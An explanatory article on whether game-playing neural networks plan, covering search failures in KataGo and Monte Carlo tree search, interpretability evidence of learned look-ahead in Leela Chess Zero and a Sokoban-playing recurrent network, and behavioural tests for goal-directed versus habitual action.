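| Wrong evaluation | No change until the search reaches an event it scores correctly, then a sudden correction | A corrected evaluation |
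| Too little depth | The trap stops working, but a longer one still works | An evaluation that recognizes the threat |
| Unexamined branch | No change until the search tries the move often enough | A higher prior for the move |

More search can occasionally make play worse, even when the model is perfect. Researchers discovered this "lookahead pathology" in artificial games in the 1980s. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) proved that it can also affect Monte Carlo tree search. In the games covered by the proof, a player in a winning position has exactly one move that keeps the win. A search of these games with a budget of $N$ positions becomes pathological, even with a perfect evaluation, if its exploration constant is at least $\sqrt{N^3/(2\log N)}$.

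For 1,000 positions, the constant is about 8,500, while Ramanujan and colleagues used 0.4 for chess. Such a large constant spreads the visits almost evenly, so good and bad moves tend to have similar averages. The proof therefore covers an extreme case, although experiments also found the problem in a range of similar games. Earlier work found that the problem is not widespread in real games but can occur in certain chess positions.

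Several causes can combine, so real results are less tidy than the table. Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the cyclic adversary at 1,600 visits per move. In each game, they found the last position KataGo could still have won and had it search that position with more visits. KataGo chose a winning move in two of the ten positions at 5,000 visits, in five at 50,000 and in eight at 500,000.

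Short traps were not always easier to avoid. In six other positions, KataGo's decisive mistake came only three moves before the capture. A search of 500,000 visits corrected five of these mistakes, but KataGo still made the sixth at 1 million visits and avoided it at 2.5 million. Depth alone is unlikely to explain this, so the search had probably explored an important move too little or averaged that move's result with too many faulty estimates.

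The fully trained adversary, which had practiced against larger searches, set longer traps. In 25 of its wins against KataGo at 10 million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win, compared with 6.4 moves in 25 wins by the earlier adversary against the smaller search. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions from games it had lost at 1 million visits, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

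## Chess: a network finds the winning move and plays another

KataGo and the older chess programs lost because their look-ahead recommended bad moves. An agent can also fail after its look-ahead has found the right move, if another part of it chooses what to play. This happens in Leela Chess Zero (Leela), the strongest chess engine built around a neural network. Researchers found signs of look-ahead inside the network, and later found thousands of puzzles in which it computes the winning move but plays a different one.

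### Why Leela is a good place to look

The complete Leela engine plans by explicit search, as AlphaZero does, but researchers can switch the search off and have the policy network choose the move by itself. The network then processes the position once, through 15 layers, and outputs a probability for every legal move. No hand-written code looks ahead, so any look-ahead must be search that the network has learned.

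Learned search is plausible in a network this strong. A bot that used only a Leela policy network reached blitz and rapid ratings above 2600 on Lichess. The network was also trained to predict how a tree search had divided its visits among the moves, so training favored anything that gives the same answers as a search. But a large collection of pattern detectors could also play this well and approximate a search's answers, as it could in the searchless chess program of Ruoss and colleagues.

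Leela's network keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates all the lists at every layer. At the end, it scores a move using only the lists for the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Based on this design, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) guessed in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that the network would also store future moves in the lists for the squares they involve.

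### Three signs of look-ahead

Jenner and colleagues needed positions that are hard to solve with simple patterns. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best line for both players. They discarded any puzzle in which a much smaller Leela network gave one of the player's correct moves more than a 10 percent chance, and any that the full network failed to solve. They also required the opponent's reply to be easy to predict, which left about 22,500 puzzles.

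In one of them, White moves a knight to g6 with check. Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third. They wanted to know whether the network uses information about the third move when it chooses the first.

Their first method, activation patching, is a causal intervention. They made a small change to the board, such as adding a pawn, that made Leela stop favoring the right move but hardly affected the smaller network. They ran Leela on both boards, then ran it again on the original board with the activations for one square at one layer replaced by those from the changed board. If this lowers the probability of the right move, the network was using information stored at that square in that layer.

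In the example, the square they had changed matters most in the early layers, h4 in the middle layers and g6 in the late ones. The same pattern holds on average. Jenner and colleagues measured the effect of patching in log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the right move. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88, enough to take a move from 50 percent to 13 percent. The largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, which would take a move from 50 percent to 37 percent.

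The second sign involves attention heads, the components that pass information between squares. Patching one head in layer 12 had a much larger effect than patching any other. This head often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's, which would be from h4 to g6 in the example. A head has 4,096 connections, one for each ordered pair of squares. Cutting only the connection between those two landing squares lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of the puzzles, a much larger effect than cutting the other 4,095 together. Look-ahead needs a connection like this, because a prediction about the rook on h4 can influence the knight move only if it reaches g6.

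Other heads seem to help compute the consequences of the third move. Jenner and colleagues identified 78 heads whose connections follow the moves of a knight, a bishop or a rook. When the third move was a rook move, for example, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information away from the square where the rook landed. In puzzles with longer lines, blocking the heads for the piece that made the third move lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

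The third sign comes from a probe trained to read the move two turns ahead from the network's activations. Given the first move's landing square, the probe predicted the third move's landing square with 92 percent accuracy. A probe trained on a copy of the network with random parameters reached only 15 percent, so most of the accuracy comes from what Leela had learned rather than from the probe solving the puzzle itself.

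### Longer lines and alternatives

Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested this with 609 puzzles chosen for their alternative lines. When Cruz changed squares that mattered to one line, the network often switched to the other. A network would behave this way if it evaluated both lines and picked the better one, or if it had two separate pattern detectors, each raising the score of its own move.

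Cruz also tested whether the network looks further ahead. Patching the fifth move's landing square had some effect in most groups of five-move puzzles. A probe could predict the seventh move with low accuracy, though still better than on a random network. The network's lookahead seems to reach its limit near the seventh move.

These results depend heavily on the type of puzzle. The head in layer 12 matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the third move lands elsewhere, as in the knight sacrifice on g6. Jenner and colleagues had noticed a similar pattern in their filtered puzzles. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83 percent of them, compared with 47 percent before filtering, and most of the effects are weaker when it lands on a different square. The evidence is therefore strongest for sacrifices, and it doesn't show that Leela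 looks ahead in every position.

### Reading a move out of every layer

Jenner and colleagues left out the puzzles that Leela gets wrong. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied those puzzles in the same network. To get a complete set of move probabilities for each layer, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero and passed the result to the part of the network that normally produces the final probabilities.

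Such a readout could be meaningless, because nobody trained the output stage to work with half-finished computations. Sandmann and colleagues therefore had the readouts play chess against each other. In a network with layers numbered 0 to 14, the readout had a rating of 609 at layer 0, 1082 at layer 10 and 1670 at layer 13, while the complete network had 2268. The early readouts play badly, but playing strength rises steadily enough to show that they reflect how the network ranks moves at those layers.

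In one puzzle, Black can force checkmate in two by capturing on f1 with the queen, and every other move loses. The complete network's first choice is to retreat the queen to c8:

| Layer | Queen takes on f1 | Queen to c8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.7% | 0.0% |
| 6 | 47.9% | 0.0% |
| 11 | 60.3% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 88.3% | 0.1% |
| 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| 14 (output) | 5.8% | 37.0% |

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten when the right move ranks first at some intermediate layer but not in the output. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solves. They counted a puzzle as forgotten only if the network also gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50 percent once the earlier correct moves had been played. This excluded combinations that the network could start but not finish. Of the forgotten puzzles,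 45.6 percent end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

Forgetting is also common in puzzles not filtered this way. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network failed about 1,140. Sandmann and colleagues' figures imply that an earlier layer had solved roughly 450 of those.

The definition of a forgotten puzzle is broad, because any intermediate layer can rank the right move first, and it may do so for a bad reason. In the example, the queen capture already leads at layer 0, long before the layers in which Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead. Early layers tend to favor captures, and 77.9 percent of the right moves in forgotten puzzles are captures. Some forgotten puzzles are also near-ties. In another mate in two, the winning queen sacrifice ends at 35.99 percent and a pawn move at 36.12 percent. Sandmann and colleagues therefore had to test for look-ahead directly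 to show that the network forgets its results.

### Look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles

They repeated all three of the earlier tests. Activation patching again showed an unusually large effect at the third move's landing square in the middle and late layers. They counted a puzzle as showing look-ahead if patching that square lowered the log odds more than did 95 percent of patches to random squares. Of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles suitable for the test, 85.9 percent met this criterion.

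The head in layer 12 was still working too. In 61.6 percent of the forgotten puzzles, cutting its connection from the third move's landing square to the first move's had a larger effect than cutting its other 4,095 connections. In the mate on f1, cutting that one connection lowered the final probability of the queen capture from 5.8 percent to 1.0 percent. So the look-ahead was still raising the probability of the right move in the output, but not by enough for the network to play it.

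Probes predicted the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy on forgotten puzzles, compared with 90 percent on solved ones. Part of this gap may be unrelated to look-ahead, because probes on an untrained network also did worse on the forgotten puzzles.

These tests show that information about the future move is present and has an effect, but not that an intermediate layer would have missed the right move without it. Sandmann and colleagues examined this in 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the right move still ranked first at layer 13. Cutting the one connection in layer 12 removed the right move from first place in 29.9 percent of them, while cutting all the head's other connections did so in 9.8 percent. Also cutting the matching connection in a second head raised the figure to 44.4 percent, against 7.5 percent for a comparable control.

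The true share is probably higher, because the information can also travel by other routes. 44.4 percent of 2,068 is already more than 900 puzzles, and a few would be enough to prove that the network can compute a solution by look-ahead and then play another move. The tests don't prove that look-ahead produced the solution in all 8,648 puzzles.

Leela also has a value head, the part of the network that estimates the outcome of the game. In 97.0 percent of forgotten puzzles, it gave a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the move the network chose. Sandmann and colleagues gave the network the positions after each move separately, so this result doesn't show that the network can identify the right move from the puzzle position. In the puzzle position itself, the value head usually misses the win too. Its average estimate of the chance of winning is 21.6 percent on forgotten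 puzzles and 63.0 percent on solved ones. After the right move, the estimate for forgotten puzzles rises to 75.6 percent. The 97.0 percent therefore shows how much one step of explicit search would help. A program that played both moves on an internal board and compared the value head's estimates would nearly always choose the right one.

### A preference for safe moves

In 87.3 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3 percent the network plays a quiet move instead of the right one. In 63.4 percent, the right move still ranks first after the network's last exchange of information between squares, so only the final step within layer 14 displaces it.

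Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers add a general preference for safe play. To measure this, they used scores from the chess engine Stockfish 8 for features such as the safety of a player's king and the threats against a player's pieces. For a feature $c$, a position $s$ and a layer with move probabilities $\pi$, they computed

$$\Delta c = \sum_m \pi(m)\,[c(s_m) - c(s)],$$

where $s_m$ is the position after move $m$. This is the average change in the feature if the layer's readout chose the move. In ordinary game positions, early and middle layers favored moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. Later layers gave more weight to protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

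They then tested whether this preference affects the choice of move. From ordinary games, they computed the direction in the network's activations that most increases its sensitivity to the opponent's threats. They shifted the layer 13 activations in the opposite direction, using a strength chosen on the general set of puzzles. The network then solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles not used to choose the strength. In the general set, it solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved.

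This shows that the network's weighting of safety can decide whether it plays the winning move. It is weaker evidence that a safety preference caused the original mistakes, because the same intervention also led the network to solve 34.4 percent of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles reward sacrifices and attacks, so making a network more aggressive should help even when no layer had already found the solution.

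Two further results support the safety explanation. Steering in random directions helped much less. Sandmann and colleagues also tried steering at layer 2, early enough to affect every later layer. In the puzzles this recovered, the right move's probability stayed close to its usual path through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the improvement came in the final layer. Early steering therefore worked mainly by weakening the late shift away from the right move, and only a little by improving the earlier solution.

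How the network computes its preference for safety remains unknown. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks but ran the interventions on only one network, so it is unclear whether the same preference causes the forgetting elsewhere.

### What training asked for

Leela's policy network learned to match the results of a search, not to solve puzzles. If that search also ranked the quiet move above the winning one, the apparent mistake would come from the training objective, because the last layer would be doing what it was trained to do.

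Sandmann and colleagues ran the forgotten puzzles through the search used in training. On average, 93.1 percent of the search's visits went to the right move, and that move received the most visits in 99.4 percent of the puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to play the solution. The readout at layer 13 was closer to the training target than the network's output was in 77.5 percent of the puzzles.

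A failure counts against planning only if the outcome is bad by the agent's own standards. Leela's failure meets that condition because the move it plays is wrong by the standard it was trained on.

The result also suggests that the mistake comes from a preference against giving up a queen. The puzzle positions most likely never occurred in training, and in the positions that did, giving up a queen was usually a bad idea. Such a preference would improve play on average but fail in rare positions, much as KataGo's suspected way of counting liberties fails on loops. The network's rating rises by about 600 points between layer 13 and the output, so the final layer helps a lot overall.

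The complete engine can correct the mistake if it searches enough, but it needs more search than it would with the readout from layer 13, which usually gives the right move a higher probability. On puzzles that the network already solves, the final layer reduces the search needed.

### Whether representing a move means considering it

A skeptic could accept these measurements and still deny that Leela looks ahead. The network might have learned a single pattern, "sacrifice the knight on g6 if a rook can reach h4". The square h4 would then causally affect the choice of move, information would flow from h4 to g6, and a probe could read the rook's destination. But the network would only be recognizing a feature of the current board, without predicting what happens after each move.

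The comparison with a random network does not answer this objection, because a random network has learned no patterns. The piece heads are better evidence. Leela's output depends on what a rook could do from a square it has not yet reached, which looks like predicting consequences. There is also evidence from layer 12, where the same head carries information between whichever squares the line involves, across thousands of positions. Cruz found that this head works on longer lines too. One memorized pattern could not explain this, although a large family of related patterns might.

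Under Bush and colleagues' definition of planning, there is strong evidence that future moves influence Leela's choice, but weaker evidence that the network uses them to evaluate the present move. Nobody has described step by step how it gets from a future move to a judgment about the present one, as researchers have begun to do for a network that plays Sokoban. We can reasonably say that Leela's policy network looks ahead in some tactical positions, but the evidence doesn't show that it is a general search algorithm.

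Forgotten puzzles are an awkward case for the definition. In the mate on f1, look-ahead raises the queen capture from 1.0 to 5.8 percent in the network's output, but doesn't change which move it plays. If planning has to decide the move, then Leela did not plan its queen retreat. That wouldn't mean the network lacks look-ahead, because the same connection helps it play the right move in thousands of solved puzzles.

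### What a missed mate proves

Leela's policy network can miss a mate in two while its look-ahead is active and pointing to the right move. So a missed forced mate doesn't prove that an agent isn't looking ahead. It had seemed the failure most likely to prove this, because almost the only other explanation is that the agent didn't play the move its look-ahead pointed to.

Such an override is called rare only at the observer's risk. The earlier illustration assumed that an agent with look-ahead would make this kind of mistake in 1 percent of tests, which allowed a single mistake to raise the probability of no planning from 50 to 95 percent. Among the filtered puzzles, Leela forgot 8,648 and solved 23,601, so it forgot about 27 percent of the two groups combined. If an agent without look-ahead missed all of them, one miss would raise the probability of no planning to only

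$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.27} \approx 79\%.$$

The figure applies to puzzles that researchers chose for their difficulty, many of them longer than a mate in two. Leela would miss far fewer wins in ordinary games. Sandmann and colleagues also excluded mates in one from the forgotten set. Overlooking an immediate checkmate is therefore still better evidence against look-ahead than overlooking a mate in two, although an override could in principle cause either.

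## Sokoban: a network that learned to plan without being told to

Researchers understand learned look-ahead better in a small network that plays Sokoban, a one-player puzzle, than in Leela. They can read the network's plans, change them, and partly explain how its weights produce them. But the network often walks in circles at the start of a level, which looks like the behavior of a program that doesn't look ahead.

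### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, the player has to push every box in a walled grid onto a target. The levels in these studies have four boxes, four targets and at most 8 by 8 open squares. The player can't pull boxes, so some mistakes are permanent. A box pushed into a corner stays there, and the level is lost unless that corner is a target. A box left in a corridor can block the way to the other boxes. A player who always makes the push that brings a box closest to a target will ruin many levels, often long before the damage is obvious.

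*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced a network called the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. It keeps a list of numbers for each square of the board and updates each list using those of the neighboring squares. The version that later researchers studied most has three layers and makes three passes through them, called ticks, before each move. The network carries its numbers over to the next move, so it can continue a computation it has already begun.

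The training was model-free, so the network learned from rewards and had no separate component for predicting what its moves would do. It had no programmed search either. It still solved 99 percent of levels it had not trained on, while a rival design built to simulate future moves solved 84 percent. It also performed well on levels with seven boxes after training on levels with four.

Guez and colleagues then held the agent still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, so that the network could process the same board repeatedly. This raised the agent's success on medium-difficulty levels by about 5 percent. They took a behaviorist approach and counted this gain as a sign of planning, along with good play on new levels and learning from little data.

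A network could show all three signs without planning. The searchless chess program of Ruoss and colleagues also plays well in positions it has never seen. Extra time could also help a collection of pattern detectors, because information in a DRC mostly travels from one square to the next, so a distant wall may take several ticks to affect a detector.

### Reading the plan

Bush and colleagues trained a DRC agent and looked for a plan inside its network. They guessed that the network would store two facts at each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either can also be "never". The board doesn't show these facts, because they depend on what the agent will do later.

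The researchers trained probes to read the answers from the 32 numbers that one layer stores for each square. These probes have only 160 parameters, so they could hardly solve the puzzle themselves, but they did far better than probes given only the board. Adding the neighboring squares' numbers barely helped, which suggests that the network stores each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

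The answers, drawn as arrows on the board, form connected routes from boxes to targets. Over the first few ticks, several routes grow at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.

The agent also revises its routes. In one level, it first planned to push a box down a corridor to the nearest target, which would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. Within a few ticks, it switched to a longer route that avoided the corridor. In another level, it planned to push two boxes to the same target, then redirected the one that could go elsewhere.

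Bush and colleagues also added a wall across a planned route after the level had begun, much like the wall in the maze example, and the agent planned a new route. It even planned routes between boxes and targets on boards where it was not present, though it sometimes lost these plans after many steps.

These are selected examples from handmade levels, so they show what the network can do but not how often it does it. A broader test covered 1,000 episodes in which the agent had to stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the plan the probes read predicted the agent's later behavior more and more accurately. During training, the agent began to benefit from extra time only once the probes could read its plans well.

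AI agents have since repeated part of this analysis. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave agents a trained network without the original paper's results. On average, the agents recovered 8.33 of the paper's 11 main findings, but they did not discover that plans grow from both ends.

### Making the agent take a longer route

A probe can read information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues tested whether the plans affect behavior. They built levels with a short route and a long one. In half of the levels, the agent walks the route itself, and in the other half it pushes a box along it. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route.

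For each possible answer $k$, such as "right" or "never", a probe has learned a direction $w_k$ in the network's activations. The researchers added this direction to the activations $g_{x,y}$ of the square at $(x,y)$:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k.$$

They wrote "never" onto squares of the short route and an arrow onto the start of the long one. The intervention succeeded only if the agent then solved the whole level by the long route. As a control, they added random directions of similar size:

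| Layer changed | Agent's route | Random control | Box's route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Each figure is an average over 200 levels and five sets of directions. The random controls for the agent's route varied widely, with standard deviations above 30 percentage points, so some random changes also diverted the agent. The learned directions worked much more reliably, and the plan read from the network afterwards usually showed the new route too.

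In ordinary levels the agent is harder to steer. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested another DRC on difficult levels from the standard collection. With a more precise intervention, they made it push a box in a chosen wrong direction 49 percent of the time. The intervention often failed when the push would have trapped the box. It worked in at least one of the three alternative directions 82.5 percent of the time. By the same measure, changing the agent's own planned path worked only 21 percent of the time. The network seems to plan mainly where the boxes go, and the agent's steps follow from that.

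### How the weights build a path

The probes show that the network has a plan, but not how it makes one. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues examined the network's weights in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). The network has 96 channels, or board-sized maps of numbers, and 59 of them store planned moves. In a "push right" channel, for example, a high value on a square means that a box on that square will be pushed right.

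To test this reading, the researchers erased what the channels had carried over from the previous step. Erasing all 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 58 percent. Erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 percent, while erasing the same number of path channels, chosen at random, cut it by 41 percent.

The network extends its plans with kernels, small grids of weights that compute a square's new value from its current value and those of its neighbors. Some kernels copy "push right" one square to the right, where the box would be after the push. Others copy it one square to the left, where the box would have to come from. These kernels therefore contain part of a model of the game, even though the network wasn't given one.

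A corridor of eight squares shows how this works. The box is on square 1 and the target on square 8, so the plan needs "push right" on squares 1 to 7. Let $r_i$ be the value on square $i$. In a simplified version of the network, each update adds the values of both neighbors,

$$r_i \leftarrow r_i + r_{i-1} + r_{i+1},$$

and then limits the result to between −2 and 1. The network first places a 1 next to the target, on square 7, and another on the box. It also keeps the path from spilling past either end:

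| Update | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two halves meet after three updates. A path that grew only from the box would need six.

Now suppose that a path has grown from the box across squares 1 to 3 and run into a wall on square 4. The network puts a strong negative value on the wall, here −2, and the same rule carries it back along the path:

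| Update | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 (wall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| 5 | 1 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| 7 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

After seven updates, the network no longer plans to move the box right. Another direction can then replace it, because the channels for different directions suppress one another on the same square and the strongest prevails. The kernels that turn a path are weaker than those that extend it straight, so the network tends to continue a path straight ahead until something stops it.

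The researchers tested the pruning by making the negative values at walls positive. In one level, the network then planned a route through the wall. They repeated the test in 512 levels, wherever a negative value had appeared next to a planned move just before that move faded. In the channels that store moves more than about ten steps ahead, changing the value kept the move from fading 85 percent of the time. In the short-term channels it did so 49 percent of the time, probably because negative values have other uses there. Four more networks, trained separately, developed the same kinds of channels and kernels.

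This answers much of the skeptic's objection to the evidence from Leela. A detector for one arrangement of boxes and walls could make a future square affect the current move, but it would not build a route square by square and then undo it on reaching a wall.

It is less clear whether the network evaluates its plans, as Bush and colleagues' definition requires. It rejects routes blocked by walls, but in 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues looked for separate values attached to competing plans and found none. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in the strict sense of generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value.

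The later work suggests that the network evaluates routes more crudely. It usually picks the shorter of two routes, but only because a shorter route tends to connect first. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this by starting the network with two partly finished routes of 13 and 7 squares. The network chose the longer route when both were two squares short of the target, but the shorter one when the longer route had three squares to go and the shorter had two. So the network compares how soon and how strongly routes connect, which is usually a good substitute for comparing their lengths. This counts as planning in Bush and colleagues' sense, but not as a search that weighs each plan's full consequences.

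The result also matters for the dispute about AlphaStar, whose training was model-free too, because it shows that such training can produce look-ahead in practice.

### Walking in circles to gain time

The trained agent sometimes walks in a loop without touching a box and ends where it started. It loses 0.1 points of reward with each step, so the loop seems wasteful. The agent looks like a stuck automaton, as the *Sphex* wasp does when she goes back into her burrow.

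In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found 13,702 such cycles in medium-difficulty levels, most of which began in the first five steps. They proposed that the agent paces to give the network more time to compute. The agent has to move at every step, but it can walk around an empty part of the level without changing the puzzle, and each step gives the network three more ticks. A four-step loop loses the agent 0.4 points, which is small compared with the 10 points for finishing a level.

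If the agent paces to gain time to plan, it should pace less when it gets that time in some other way. When the researchers made it stand still for six steps at the start of a level, about 75 percent of the early cycles disappeared. The wait left the board unchanged, so there is no obvious reason it would have reduced the cycling if that were just a habit at the start of a level.

They also held the agent still just before it would have begun a cycle, for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60 percent of levels, the agent then made the same moves for at least 30 steps as it had made after the original cycle, so walking the cycle itself had mattered little in those levels.

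The plans inside the network changed as the explanation predicts, too. The researchers compared steps inside cycles with steps taken equally late in other episodes on hard levels. They measured the quality of a plan by its F1 score, which rises to 100 percent when a probe finds all the future box pushes and predicts no false ones:

| | In cycles | Outside cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the plan at the start | 51.1% | 68.1% |
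| Improvement per step, in percentage points | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Squares added to the plan per step | 2.03 | 1.37 |

The agent tends to pace in cycles when its plan is poor, and the plan then improves about 60 percent faster than usual. The two distributions overlap, so some cycles may be accidents.

Finally, the researchers trained new agents that could choose to stand still. When standing still was penalized less than walking, these agents stood still more often, but the total number of steps they spent in cycles, including those standing still, stayed about the same. They still waited, but they replaced much of their pacing with standing still.

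Together, these results are strong evidence that most early cycles give the network more time to compute. They don't show that the network represents the cycles as a way to gain time. A probe trained to detect whether the agent was in a cycle scored only 31 percent, against 13 percent for always answering yes. Training may simply have favored harmless moves whenever the plan was unfinished.

The agent also walks in cycles until time runs out when it has made a level impossible to solve. Those loops can't improve a plan to finish the level, because no such plan exists. To tell the two kinds of loop apart, someone watching a single loop would need to know when it happened or whether extra time made it go away.

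### What the extra time prevents

On medium-difficulty levels, standing still for six steps raises the agent's success rate by 4.7 percentage points. The agent solves an additional 6.9 percent of these levels but fails 2.2 percent that it would otherwise have solved.

The levels that the agent solves only with extra time are mostly ones in which it would otherwise have been too greedy. Without that time, it pushes the first box onto a target about four steps earlier than when it succeeds. In one of these levels, it starts with the wrong box, then blocks a second box's route while moving a third, and fails the level. When it waits six steps first, it moves the boxes in an order that leaves room for all of them.

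The network failed here because it acted on its plan for the nearby box before it had finished planning the rest. An observer who saw only the blocked box could reasonably call the agent short-sighted, but not conclude that it never looked ahead.

The benefit of waiting shrinks slightly beyond 16 steps. The agent solves one level after waiting 16 or fewer steps but fails it after waiting 32 or more.

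### Levels this planner fails

One rare failure looks even more like a stuck habit than pacing does. In a level with two boxes near one target, the agent pushes the first box onto the target, pushes it off to make room for the second, then pushes the second off to put the first one back, and repeats this indefinitely. Taufeeque and colleagues compare this to Sussman's anomaly, described by the computer scientist Gerald Sussman in 1973, in which a planning program that handles each part of a goal separately undoes one part by achieving another. The agent usually resolves such conflicts, but it doesn't in this level.

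In another handmade level, two routes to a box are equally good. The agent takes three steps to the right, then turns around and goes left. When the researchers wrote either route into the network's plan, the agent followed it without hesitating. It had wasted steps because it had two plans and had not yet chosen between them.

Board size causes a different kind of failure. The network's normal output works only for boards of 10 by 10 squares, including the outer walls, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with a simple readout that works on any size. With this readout, the agent solved 64 of 484 human-made levels that were larger in both dimensions and 221 of 486 that fit the original size. Some of the failures may come from the readout, which matched the normal output's move only 78 percent of the time on medium-difficulty levels.

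The researchers also built long zigzag corridors, which are easy for people because there is only one way to go. The agent solved those up to 15 by 15 squares but failed on every larger one, no matter how much extra time it had.

The later study of the weights traced this failure to the values in the path channels, which fade as a path gets longer and, on a large board, die out before the two ends meet. The network was trained only on small boards, where its weights were strong enough. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain and update the plan by 1.2, the network solved zigzags up to 25 by 25 without further training. Much larger increases made the plans chaotic or left them stuck on a wrong path.

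Unlike a tree search that stops too soon, this network doesn't benefit from extra time, because the path fades as fast as the network can extend it. So an agent that doesn't improve with more computation may still be a planner with limited look-ahead.

Nobody knows how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can make the network switch to a worse plan for no apparent reason.

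### How far the findings reach

A DRC is unusually well suited to this analysis. It keeps separate numbers for every square, and a push affects only neighboring squares, so the network can store a path on the board as a path in its memory. Guez and colleagues found that an otherwise similar recurrent network without this layout solved only 74 percent of levels. A network that plays a game without a fixed grid would have to store its plans in some other form, and probes for individual squares would not detect them.

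Memory between moves matters less for planning than for pacing. Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 study also covered a network that has no such memory. Probes could read long plans from it, but it had to build each plan from scratch at every step, layer by layer. Walking in a loop doesn't help such a network, because the same board leads to the same computation.

Networks with memory can spread planning over several moves. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, applied Bush and colleagues' probes to Sokoban agents with two and four layers. The two-layer agent began with a less complete plan than the four-layer agent but caught up over the next few steps, and they performed almost equally well.

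They also trained language models that carry information from one word fragment to the next, and again the best designs with memory needed fewer layers than those without. But they measured only how well these models predicted text and did not look for plans inside them. Bush and colleagues found preliminary signs of planning in a simplified version of Pac-Man, which, like Sokoban, is played on a grid. They consider it an open question whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

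## Behavioral tests that separate planning from habit

Taufeeque and colleagues learned much about why their Sokoban agent walks in circles by making it stand still first. An outside observer can learn more from a controlled change like this than from a long list of defeats, because the observer can predict how a planner would respond and how an agent acting from habit would respond.

Psychologists have designed such tests for decades, first for rats and later for people. They call an action goal-directed if the animal chooses it for its expected outcome, and a habit if a cue triggers it regardless of the outcome's current value. A habit is therefore much like the stored response of an amortized policy.

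### Making the reward worthless

The standard test is outcome devaluation, which *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) traces to the psychologists Adams and Dickinson. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. In its home cage, which has no lever, researchers then either let it eat pellets until it is full or make it sick after it eats them. Then they return it to the lever. A planner expects pellets it no longer wants, so it should press less at once. A habit learner has learned only that pressing is rewarded, and nothing in the home cage changed that, so it should keep pressing at first.

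The researchers give no pellets during the test, because a habit learner that received unpleasant pellets could gradually stop pressing through trial and error. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes a version with two levers that produce pellets of different flavors, only one of which becomes worthless. A sick rat might press less in general, but only a rat that knows what each lever produces will avoid the one that produces the worthless flavor.

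After moderate training, rats press less for food that has become worthless, but after extensive training they keep pressing. *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training* reports the same for mice, which pressed less only if their training had been short. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (Iguchi et al., 2017), rats adjusted midway through training but not early or late. An animal may therefore fail the test because it hasn't yet learned what its actions produce. Each result applies only to the stage of training tested.

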